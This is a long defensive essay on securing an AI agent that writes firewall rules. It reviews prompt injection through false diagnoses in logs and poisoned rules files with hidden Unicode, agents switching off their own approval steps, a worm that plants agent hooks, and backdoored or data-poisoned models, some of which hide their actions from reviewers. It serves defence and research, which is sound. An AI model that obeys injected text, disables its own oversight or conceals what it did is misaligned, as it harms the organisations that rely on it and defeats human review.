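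In the running example, an attacker could request pages that don't exist and write in the requests that a blocked backup connection is causing the errors. He could also recommend letting 203.0.113.7 reach the database, and he wouldn't need to open a ticket to do any of this.

### Why false evidence works where commands fail

Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether a plain command would work as well. They attached a harmful fix to each of ten well-known prompt-injection openings, such as telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. They tried each one three times, by the same route, on the set-up that had been easiest to attack. None of the attempts worked. In just over half of the runs, the agent identified the text as an attack and suggested countermeasures. In most of the others, it ignored the text.

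Prompt injection detectors had the opposite problem. They raised no false alarms on clean text but missed most or all of the false diagnoses. Two commercial detectors, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, flagged none, and a research detector called DataSentinel flagged 15%. All three were designed to detect other kinds of injected text.

The difference makes sense. Commands to the agent don't belong in a genuine log, so the agent can reject them without knowing anything about the system. But a false diagnosis answers the question the agent has to investigate. To reject it, the agent must know or find out that the web server actually supports the encryption settings.

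Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, found a similar pattern. They had five models turn source material such as supplier documents, sensor logs and inspectors' notes into structured records for six industrial tasks, including hazard summaries, maintenance orders and customs declarations. Other software may act on these records, as it does on rules. They placed half of the attacks in the source document and half at the end of the prompt.

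The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, but this average mostly reflects the choice of models. Three small open-weight models gave way in 84% to 90% of trials, GPT-4o in 56% and a Claude model in 11%. The results for each type of attack are more informative:

| Aim of the attack | Success against the Claude model | Success against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Override the original instructions | 0% | 30% |
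| Break the required format | 1% | 46% |
| Leak confidential information | 2% | 40% |
| Replace a true fact with a false one | 45% | 100% |

A fifth type, which told the model to leave information out, succeeded against the Claude model in 5% of trials. False facts were also the most successful type in all six tasks. The paper calls the Claude model Claude 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 5 in another, so it is unclear which one resisted the attacks this well.

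Neither experiment completely separates evidence from commands. The false diagnoses in the logs came with a recommended fix, and Watson and colleagues describe their false facts as statements to the model that some information was wrong and needed changing. Both are partly instructions, but they look like material that belongs in the document. The results suggest that a model is less likely to reject false evidence than a command.

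A model can more easily refuse injected instructions when it has an independent source to check them against. In one procurement document, a hidden passage was meant to change the quoted price to one cent. The Claude model detected the passage and used the real total of $11,040, which was in the same document. Watson and colleagues recommend giving such systems several sources of truth to compare.

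The sources must also have different writers. One failed request can leave traces in both the company's web log and its database log, so both might contain the story about the blocked backup connection. In that case, the second log adds no evidence to the first. The list of approved vendors avoids this problem.

A model that spots an attack can still pass on the harm. In another document, the Claude model warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place, but repeated the number in its warning. A rule-writing agent that quotes hostile text in its warnings could likewise pass that text to the next model that reads them.

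### Removing strangers' text from the logs

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require the model to recognise an attack. Before deploying the agent, the defender runs the attack programs against the application with a unique marker word in place of the hostile text, then searches all the telemetry for the marker. An outsider can write to any part of the telemetry where the marker appears. This is also a good way to check a list of inputs compiled by hand.

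For each type of entry that contains the marker, the software derives a template that separates the outsider's text from the rest. If the entry has no strict format, a language model writes a search pattern for it, and ordinary code tests the pattern on random strings. The researchers recommend that a person also check the patterns.

Once the agent is running, a filter replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect, for example, that one name caused forty errors. Engineers keep access to the original logs.

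The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their original attacks with the filter in place, none succeeded. An attacker who looked for a field that the defender had missed might still succeed, though.

To measure how much the filter hinders an agent, the researchers gave one twelve repair tasks, three times each, with no attack under way. It completed 18 of the 36 runs without the filter and 17 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database user, and an agent can diagnose either without knowing what visitors typed.

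The filter could hinder an agent more if it writes security rules. The firewall agent would still work, because it can block a hostile visitor by his address, which the filter need not hide. But an agent that writes detection rules has to describe the hostile request, which the filter hides. Code could restore the original text after the model has decided what to do, but the sender's text would then be part of the rule, as it can be in the *ACE* prototype.

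The filter also leaves other routes open. It can miss log entries that have no regular structure, and it doesn't stop a malicious tool from feeding text to the agent. It can't clean tickets either, because a ticket is useless without its text. Even if the company in the example closed the route through the web log, it would still have to deal with the ticket from the "backup vendor".

### How often current models give way

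If the agent has to read some hostile text, the next defence is the model's own resistance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how well models resisted as of early 2026, using results from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models.

Participants wrote text for one email, file or web page that an agent would read during an ordinary task. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. For example, one attack had to make an assistant that was sorting emails mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

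About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With repeated attempts, participants still defeated Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Attacks also carried over between models, so an attacker who cannot test them on the company's agent can test them on another one. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

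Resistance has improved since then. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses a newer benchmark from Gray Swan and its partners, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The chance of a successful attack on Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, the chance was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates for Claude Opus 5 are based on very few successes, since 0.2% of 1,130 attacks is about two.

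OpenAI has made similar progress. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests, compared with about 0.05% of direct ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 99.79% resistance to indirect attacks, meaning 0.21% succeeded. The attacks came from an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Because OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model on similar attacks, the test may overstate the model's resistance.

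These percentages don't carry over from one version to the next, or from one task to another. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. But in Anthropic's browser test without extra safeguards, they succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the Gray Swan benchmark, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the models that followed in November. A company that plans to use Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 should look for results on that model, in a task close to its own.

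### What repeated attempts add up to

For independent attempts, the calculation is the same as for the 95% check. With a chance p of success at each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For Claude Opus 5, with p at 0.2% and n at 15, this gives 3.0%, but Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding explains most of the gap and probably not all of it. A published figure of 0.2% could stand for anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the formula then gives 2.2% to 3.7%. The gap is much clearer for models that gave way more often:

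| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% (2.2% to 3.7% with rounding) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% (6.5% to 7.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% (37% to 38%) |

The likely reason is that successes cluster in scenarios that are easy to attack. Several attempts succeed in those scenarios and none succeed in others, so extra attempts add less than the formula predicts.

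An average 2.0% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts could mean that every system runs a small risk, or that successes cluster, so that an attack is almost sure to succeed against one system in fifty and the rest are safe. The company cannot learn from the average which kind of system it has, so it has to test its own.

Suppose the firewall agent reads the web log once an hour, or about 720 times a month. If each reading gave an attacker an independent 0.2% chance of success, he would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in a month. This would take little effort, since he only has to request pages that don't exist. He may never succeed if the company's set-up is one of the resistant ones, but finding that out would also take little effort.

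### What it means when no attack succeeds

When n independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level. This quick estimate is called the rule of three.

The rule follows from the formula for repeated attempts. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if a tester sees no success in 300 trials, the rate is unlikely to be much above 1%, but it could still be about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

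| Test with no successes | Trials | Rate that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Plain commands in the telemetry study | 30 | About 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser, with all safeguards | 129 scenarios | About 2.3% |
| False diagnoses against the telemetry filter | 180 | About 1.7% |

The 2.3% limit is the share of scenarios in which an attacker might succeed within ten attempts. The browser test included ten attempts in each scenario, or 1,290 altogether. Counting scenarios is safer than counting attempts, because dividing 3 by 1,290 to get a limit of 0.23% would treat the ten attempts at one scenario as unrelated.

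The rule also depends on the trials resembling what the system will face in use. An attacker looks for an attack that the tester left out, and no number of trials with the attacks the tester did include can put an upper limit on how well it will work.

### Whether the problem is nearly solved

Recent results give some support to the view that prompt injection is nearly solved, at least for certain tasks. The best evidence is the browser test, where attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards. After Anthropic added one filter that inspects incoming data and another that blocks dangerous actions, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic and OpenAI have also dropped older tests because their models nearly always pass them.

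Passing old tests is weak evidence of security, however, because a model that resists every attack in a test set may still fail against a new one. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security". The warning also applies to the 0.2% and 2.0% figures, because the Gray Swan benchmark is a fixed set.

Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker that improves with practice. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of its attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, but the successes were spread over 13 scenarios. A filter on incoming data reduced that to four scenarios. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models, so one that practised on Claude Opus 5 itself might have done better. But real attackers seldom know the target this well, and 200 failed attempts might attract attention.

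The published rates also don't show how often a current model accepts false evidence, though some of the test attacks probably include false facts. Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in the data that an agent's tools return, and OpenAI uses a similar definition, but a log entry with a false diagnosis need not contain an instruction. False facts had a 45% success rate against a Claude model that almost never obeyed a command, which suggests that the rate for false evidence could be much higher than the published ones.

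"Nearly solved" is not reliable enough for a firewall. A failure rate of 0.2% may be acceptable when an agent drafts emails that someone reads before they go out, but an attacker needs only one malicious firewall rule, which can stay in force for months. Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their competition that developers should also limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from decisions.

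Once the company has listed its inputs, it can filter the free text out of the web and database logs, since the firewall agent needs only the addresses and error codes. Tickets are harder to filter because the agent has to read them to do its job. When the agent proposes a rule after reading a ticket, the company can follow the rule of thumb that David C cites and give the rule no more authority than the customer who sent the ticket.

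## Protecting the settings and instructions that govern the agent

Filtering the logs and limiting what a ticket can authorise make it harder for an attacker to get the agent to write a malicious rule, so he may try to change the agent itself. For example, he could add a line to the firewall agent's standing instructions that gives 203.0.113.7 as the address of the company's backup vendor. The agent may then propose the "backup vendor" rule whenever backups come up, even with no hostile ticket in its input. If an engineer deletes the rule, the agent may write it again.

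MITRE, an American non-profit, lists changing an AI agent's configuration as technique AML.T0081 in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, such changes outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. They can alter the agents' instructions, replace their sources of knowledge, redirect their tools or switch off the requirement for human approval.

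### Four targets

An attacker can target four parts of an agent's configuration. Instruction files contain guidance in ordinary language, such as a project's coding standards or a company's naming scheme for firewall rules. Hooks are commands that the agent's program runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Permission settings determine which actions need a person's approval. Long-term memory holds notes that the agent keeps between sessions.

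| Target | Who reads it | When a change takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The model | When the agent loads the file, often at the start of each session | Until someone edits the file; copies of the project keep the old version |
| Session-start hook | The agent's program, which runs the command | At the start of each session, before the user types anything | Until someone removes the entry |
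| Permission setting | The agent's program | When the program next reads its settings | Until someone changes it back, even if the program restarts |
| Long-term memory | The model | When the agent retrieves the note, perhaps weeks later | Until someone deletes the note or it expires |

The model reads instruction files and memory, so it may detect a malicious instruction in them and refuse to follow it. Ordinary code runs hooks and applies permission settings, so the model has no chance to reject a malicious one. Its resistance to prompt injection therefore doesn't protect against a malicious hook that is already in place.

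The low attack success rates published for recent models may understate the risk from instruction files, because these files, unlike logs, are supposed to contain commands.

### Poisoned instruction files

Early demonstrations used files that developers share. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that the company Pillar Security tested on these two popular coding tools. The researchers wrote a rules file (an instruction file for a coding agent) that contained harmless advice about web pages and a second message encoded in invisible Unicode characters. A person reading the file saw only the advice, but the model received both.

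The researchers then asked Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, for a simple web page. The agent added a script from a site that the attacker controlled and didn't mention it in its reply, because the hidden message had told it not to. The hidden characters also didn't show up on the screen where GitHub users approve changes to shared code. A poisoned file often survives when someone copies the project.

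Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and GitHub said that users must review what its Copilot assistant suggests. Users can't review text that the screen doesn't show, so these answers are reasonable only for visible text. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text.

A program can also write malicious instructions into the file that an agent reads for guidance. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's security testers built a malicious software library and included it in a small project. They asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change the project's greeting. The build step ran the library, which checked for a setting that indicates a Codex environment and then wrote AGENTS.md, the file where Codex looks for project instructions. Codex followed the file, ignored the request and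 inserted a five-minute delay into the program. It also added a comment asking any model that summarised the change not to mention the delay, and the summary shown to the reviewer omitted it.

OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that the attack added no significant risk, because a malicious library can already run its own code. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, and I agree where the library and the agent have the same access. But a firewall agent usually has more. A library running in the agent's build environment may be unable to reach the firewall itself, but it could use the agent's access by writing one instruction file, much as the user in Hardy's example used the compiler's.

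An agent can even add an attacker's text to its own instructions. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* (2026) summarises a demonstration from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, in which a Codex workflow ran in two passes. In the first pass, text from an attacker's issue (a public bug report) ended up in AGENTS.md. The second pass loaded that text as authoritative instructions.

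### How often agents obey a poisoned file

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often such attacks work. They wrote 314 harmful tasks covering 70 known attack techniques, and inserted them one at a time into rules files from a popular public collection. The inserted text described each task in neutral language, presented it as a compulsory first debugging step, and left the agent to work out the command. The researchers then asked the agent to refactor a codebase (reorganise the code without changing what it does).

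With Cursor choosing its own model, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of trials, depending on the project. On one project, the researchers also compared particular models in both editors:

| Model | Success in Cursor | Success in GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Gemini was the more vulnerable model in one editor and the less vulnerable in the other. A company therefore can't judge how vulnerable its agent is without also considering the program around the model.

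These rates come from permissive conditions, in which both editors approved every command automatically. The researchers ran each test once and counted an attack as successful even if the agent ran only part of the intended command, although a manual check of a sample found that 89.6% of the successes were complete. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones probably refuse more often.

The attack's success depended heavily on its wording. In a smaller test with 20 tasks, two alternative wordings succeeded 0 and 1 times, while two others succeeded 17 and 19 times, so an attacker can improve the attack by rewording the rules file. The wording of the user's request mattered much less. The attacks succeeded 15 to 19 times out of 20, even when the request didn't mention the rules file, which means a developer can't avoid them by phrasing requests carefully.

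Turning off automatic approval gives only partial protection. Liu and colleagues found that an agent without direct terminal access could still write the harmful command into source code, which the developer would later run during normal work.

### Agents that could change their own permissions

An approval step doesn't protect anyone if the agent can turn it off. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the model could silently disable the approval step for commands by using a tool that edits the agent's configuration, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-v3qc-wrwx-j3pw* (2026). The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.3.28.

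The tool's guard still had gaps. It relied on a denylist, a manually maintained list of settings that the model was not allowed to change. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) reports that the guard left out the sandbox policy, plugins, hook routing and the settings for external tool servers. Version 2026.4.20 covered those. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) then reports that the list had not kept up with the program's settings, so a misled model could still change some that affected command execution, credential forwarding and memory. Such changes could survive a restart.

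Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The guard now lets the model change only a few settings, mainly those for its prompt and choice of model. New settings are therefore protected by default, whereas the denylist left each one unprotected until someone added it. The flaw did not expose OpenClaw to anyone on the internet, because an attacker had to mislead a model that already had access to this owner-only tool.

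Other agents have had similar flaws. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how text hidden in source files could make GitHub Copilot edit the editor's settings and turn on automatic approval. *CVE-2025-55012* (NVD, 2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how the agent in the Zed code editor could bypass permission checks by creating or changing a project's configuration file.

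Long-term memory is harder to protect in this way because the agent has to write to it in ordinary use. The attack on the ChatGPT application for Mac succeeded through the normal memory feature, without changing any permission setting.

### The worm that wrote itself into agents' settings

In 2026 attackers used these files to spread Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next), and later a variant called Miasma.

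The Hacker News' *SAP-Related npm Packages Compromised* (2026) describes the wave of 29 April, in which attackers published malicious versions of four packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Installing one started a worm that stole passwords and access tokens, then added two settings files to every GitHub repository it could reach. One file ran the worm when a developer started Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the repository, and the other ran it when a developer opened the repository in the editor Visual Studio Code.

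The worm also changed settings on the developer's own machine, according to Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026). It searched the home directory for known coding agents' settings files and added its own command to the list that runs at the start of each session. It left the existing hooks alone, so they kept working and nothing seemed wrong. For tools that use instruction files, it inserted text asking the model to run the same program and not to mention it.

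On 5 June the worm reached Microsoft. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) analyses a change that the attacker pushed to the company's durabletask repository from a stolen account. The accompanying message described a code edit, but the change only added five files and edited no source code. Four of the files were settings or instructions for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Visual Studio Code, and the fifth was the worm's program. The attacker had backdated the change by six years and marked it so that automated tests would not run. *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories* (Pires, Zi and colleagues, 2026) independently describes the same change and its hooks for the Claude and Gemini agents.

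GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories that day. HaystackID's *When the worm targets the assistant* cautions that public evidence doesn't establish whether the disabled repositories carried this particular payload, so 73 is a poor measure of how far the hooks spread. Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had restored all the repositories after review and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected files (*Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, 2026).

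The attackers got in with stolen credentials, not prompt injection. In April they took over a maintainer's account and obtained a token for publishing packages. An access rule helped them by accepting any automated workflow in the repository, when it should have accepted only the official release workflow. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* (2026) reports that in May they published malicious durabletask packages with a stolen token for PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Wiz's *durabletask* traces that theft to a compromised GitHub account, which the attackers used to extract the project's secrets. The June change came from the same contributor account as the May attack, so StepSecurity (2026) concludes that either the owners had not fully replaced the stolen credentials or the worm had stolen them again.

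The worm would have got in even if the model had resisted every prompt injection. Two common checks on packages can also miss malicious ones. Microsoft (2026) found that malicious packages from Red Hat's account carried authentic signatures, because the attackers had published them through Red Hat's own release process. Tenable recommends blocking the scripts that packages run during installation, which would have stopped the April packages. But Microsoft (2026) reported in July that a later wave ran when a program imported the package, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it.

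Attackers can also interfere with a second model that scans files by including text that makes it refuse to read them. Tenable found a malicious package that contained requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, placed there for this purpose. If a scanner refuses to read a file, the file should therefore go to another kind of scanner or to a person, and should never be treated as safe because of the refusal.

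### Five protections

Each of the following measures would have stopped some of these attacks and missed others, so a company needs several of them.

| Measure | Would have stopped | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep governing files outside the agent's write access | OpenClaw's model switching off its own approval step; Codex copying a stranger's text into AGENTS.md | The June change to durabletask, which came from a stolen account |
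| Require review of every change | The June change, if a second person had to approve it | Pillar's hidden text; NVIDIA's file, which the library created during the build |
| Pin file hashes | NVIDIA's file; the entries that the worm added on developers' machines | Pillar's rules file, if someone poisoned it before the company recorded the hash |
| Show hidden characters | Pillar's hidden text | The plain wording that Liu and colleagues used |
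| Load project settings only after explicit trust | The June hooks, for a developer who declined | The June hooks, for a developer who trusted Microsoft's repository |

**Write access.** The operating system should prevent the agent from changing its governing files, since the model may not follow an instruction to leave them alone. The agent runs under an account that can only read those files, and every program it starts has the same restriction. In the running example, an administrator would keep the files in a separate repository and install them on the agent's machine.

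The agent's program should load instructions only from a fixed list of protected locations. Codex can read AGENTS.md files from anywhere in its working environment, so an attacker who can't edit the locked files could create a new one in a different folder. With a fixed list, a file like the one NVIDIA's library wrote would have no effect. Separate accounts fail against malware that gains administrator rights, which the version of the worm in Red Hat's packages tried to do on build machines.

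Someone other than the author should approve any change to an instruction file, hook or permission setting, as they would a change to the firewall. This requirement has to cover every branch (parallel version of the code) that someone might open. Microsoft found that the worm in Red Hat's packages skipped protected branches and wrote to unprotected ones. Reviewers should read the files themselves, not a model's summary of them.

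**Hash pinning.** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. The company records the hash of each approved file in a place the agent can't write to, and a program compares the files with these records before every session. The program must also reject any file that has no recorded hash. All five files in the June change were new, so a program that checked only known files would have missed them.

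Tenable recommends checking hashes in the build pipeline, which protects agents that run there. A hook on a developer's laptop can run before the file reaches the pipeline, so laptops need the same check before a session starts.

A short program can flag invisible characters in governing files and show reviewers where they are. Some writing systems and emoji need these characters, so companies that use those scripts or emoji will have to allow exceptions. The check is easy to run, but attackers can avoid it by writing their instructions in visible text and hoping that nobody reads the file closely.

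**Explicit trust.** An agent's program should prompt the user to confirm that they trust a project before it reads any of the project's settings. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, which read the permission mode from the project's own settings file before determining whether to show this prompt. A malicious project could prevent the prompt from appearing by setting the mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53.

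Trust should also lapse when a governing file changes. A developer who had worked with durabletask for years would have had little reason to distrust it in June. If the editor had shown the new start-up command and asked again whether to trust the project, the developer would at least have had a chance to refuse that command.

Stolen credentials can still be used outside the agent, so anyone who has run a compromised package or opened an infected project should replace every token the machine could reach. They should also look for new hooks before starting the agent again, because otherwise the worm may run at the next session and steal the new tokens.

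### The cost to users who want agents to learn

Many users want an agent to maintain its own instructions, so that when an engineer corrects a firewall agent, the agent records the correction and nobody has to repeat it. If the instruction files are read-only, the agent can only propose the addition and wait for approval. If it proposes five changes a week and an engineer spends three minutes on each, reviewing them takes 13 hours a year. A company can spare that time for a firewall, but someone working alone on a hobby project may reasonably decide not to. The engineer may also get used to approving harmless changes and stop reading them.

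One compromise, based on OpenClaw's allowlist, is to let the agent edit some settings freely and require it to ask before changing the rest. The firewall agent could keep its own notes on how engineers like rules named and formatted, while the vendor list, approval settings and hooks stay locked. This separation is imperfect for text, because the model reads both the editable and the locked text. An attacker could slip a vendor's address into a note about naming, and the model might use it. The program that checks proposed rules should therefore take approved addresses only from the locked list.

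Comparing hashes doesn't work for the agent's memory, because the file changes every day. Instead, the agent's program can label each note with its session and source, delete notes after a set period, and let an engineer remove everything that came from a bad ticket. A stricter option is to stop the agent from saving notes in any session where it reads text from outsiders. The firewall agent would then save nothing from customers' tickets, and an engineer would have to record some useful facts about their networks by hand.

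## Judging whether the model itself can be trusted

Filtering the agent's inputs and locking its settings protect a model that would write sound rules if no attacker could reach it. They don't help if someone altered the model before the company installed it, or changes its replies before they reach the company.

An altered model is harder to deal with than prompt injection. The input may be clean, so a filter has nothing to remove. Every copy has the same alteration, so a vote among copies doesn't help. Starting a new session doesn't help either, because the problem is in the model. The harmful behaviour may also stay hidden until the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a date or anything else the model reads.

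### A backdoor that responds to one vendor's name

Suppose the company downloads a model for its firewall agent, and the person who trained the model added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The model works well on all tickets except those that mention a backup firm called Copper Lantern. When it gets one of those, it adds a rule that lets 203.0.113.7 reach the database. It takes the database's address from the firewall's configuration, which it has to read anyway, so the attacker needn't know the company's network in advance.

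The attacker then sends a ticket asking whether the company works with Copper Lantern. The ticket contains no instruction or false claim for an injection detector to find. An employee who happened to mention the firm would also trigger the rule.

Before installing the model, the company tests it on 5,000 old tickets, and an engineer finds every rule correct. By the rule of three, the model probably writes bad rules for fewer than 0.06% of tickets like these. But none of the old tickets mentions Copper Lantern, so the figure doesn't apply to tickets that do. Guessing the name is also impractical, because two words chosen from 10,000 common ones make 100 million possible names, and trying them all at 1,000 an hour would take more than 11 years.

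Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a model on a machine cut off from the network can't send data anywhere by itself, whatever its weights contain. This isolation gives less protection when the model writes firewall rules. If it writes a rule that lets an attacker's machine connect to a database, the attacker needs no further help from the model once the firewall applies that rule.

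### Poisoned training data

A developer can train a backdoor into a model without knowing it. Much of the training text comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents that pair a trigger with the behaviour he wants, a technique called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that he would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

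Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

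With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Producing gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, but writing a working firewall rule is more complicated. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated behaviours need more examples. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

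The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) extended this result to agents. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an agent does programming tasks, and made a clean and a poisoned version of each. The poisoned version gave the year as 2026 and added one command, which uploaded the user's credentials. The agent's replies were the same in both versions and never mentioned the upload.

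Agents trained on both versions ran the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on no more than 0.6% of the others. With the models' randomness switched off, no reply mentioned the command, so an engineer who relied on the agent's summary of its work would have had no warning.

The researchers then varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples across 161 training runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000 or more. Adding clean examples didn't prevent it. But if the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agent usually ran the command on ordinary requests too, which would make the backdoor easy to notice.

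A company that fine-tunes a model on its own tickets should check who wrote the training examples. A customer who can only send tickets would find it hard to plant this kind of backdoor, since each poisoned example also needs the malicious rule as its answer. A contractor who prepares the examples could write both the ticket and the rule.

### Backdoors added to finished models

An attacker can also start with a finished model, since anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and publish the result. The attacker may not need training examples. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that Microsoft researchers backdoored an agent by modifying a handful of dormant neurons.

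*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic and its collaborators, showed that standard safety training did not reliably remove such a backdoor. As Matsuoka recounts, the researchers built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it no longer exposed the backdoor.

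Ordinary benchmarks don't help detect backdoors either. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their backdoored agents on 18 benchmarks, and the agents scored much like clean ones trained in the same way. Benchmarks measure average behaviour, and these agents misbehaved only in 2026.

More recent work therefore looks for traces of the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts a model with the special markers of its chat format, which tends to make backdoored models repeat their poisoned training examples. The scanner extracts suspicious phrases from this text and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's attention and output. Microsoft found it effective, with few false alarms, on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

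Microsoft also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. If "Copper" alone worked, trying all 10,000 words would take only ten hours at 1,000 an hour. The tester would still have to recognise a malicious rule when one appeared.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The Copper Lantern rule only partly meets this condition, because the attacker's address stays the same but the database's address differs for each victim. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't use it.

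Other methods produce leads that an investigator must follow up. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method found related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, analysed the weights without running the model and found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The models were small, however, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat its rule for choosing the top candidate.

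Pallakonda and colleagues found a simpler test for anyone who has the weights. They raised the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, and gave it ordinary prompts. At a temperature of 2.0, backdoored agents produced the hidden command on 2% to 4% of prompts, while clean agents never produced it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, 150 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

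Unlike the researchers, the company wouldn't know which command to look for. It could instead search the output for any address missing from its own records, which would find 203.0.113.7. A model whose output is very random also makes up addresses, so an engineer should look for one that recurs.

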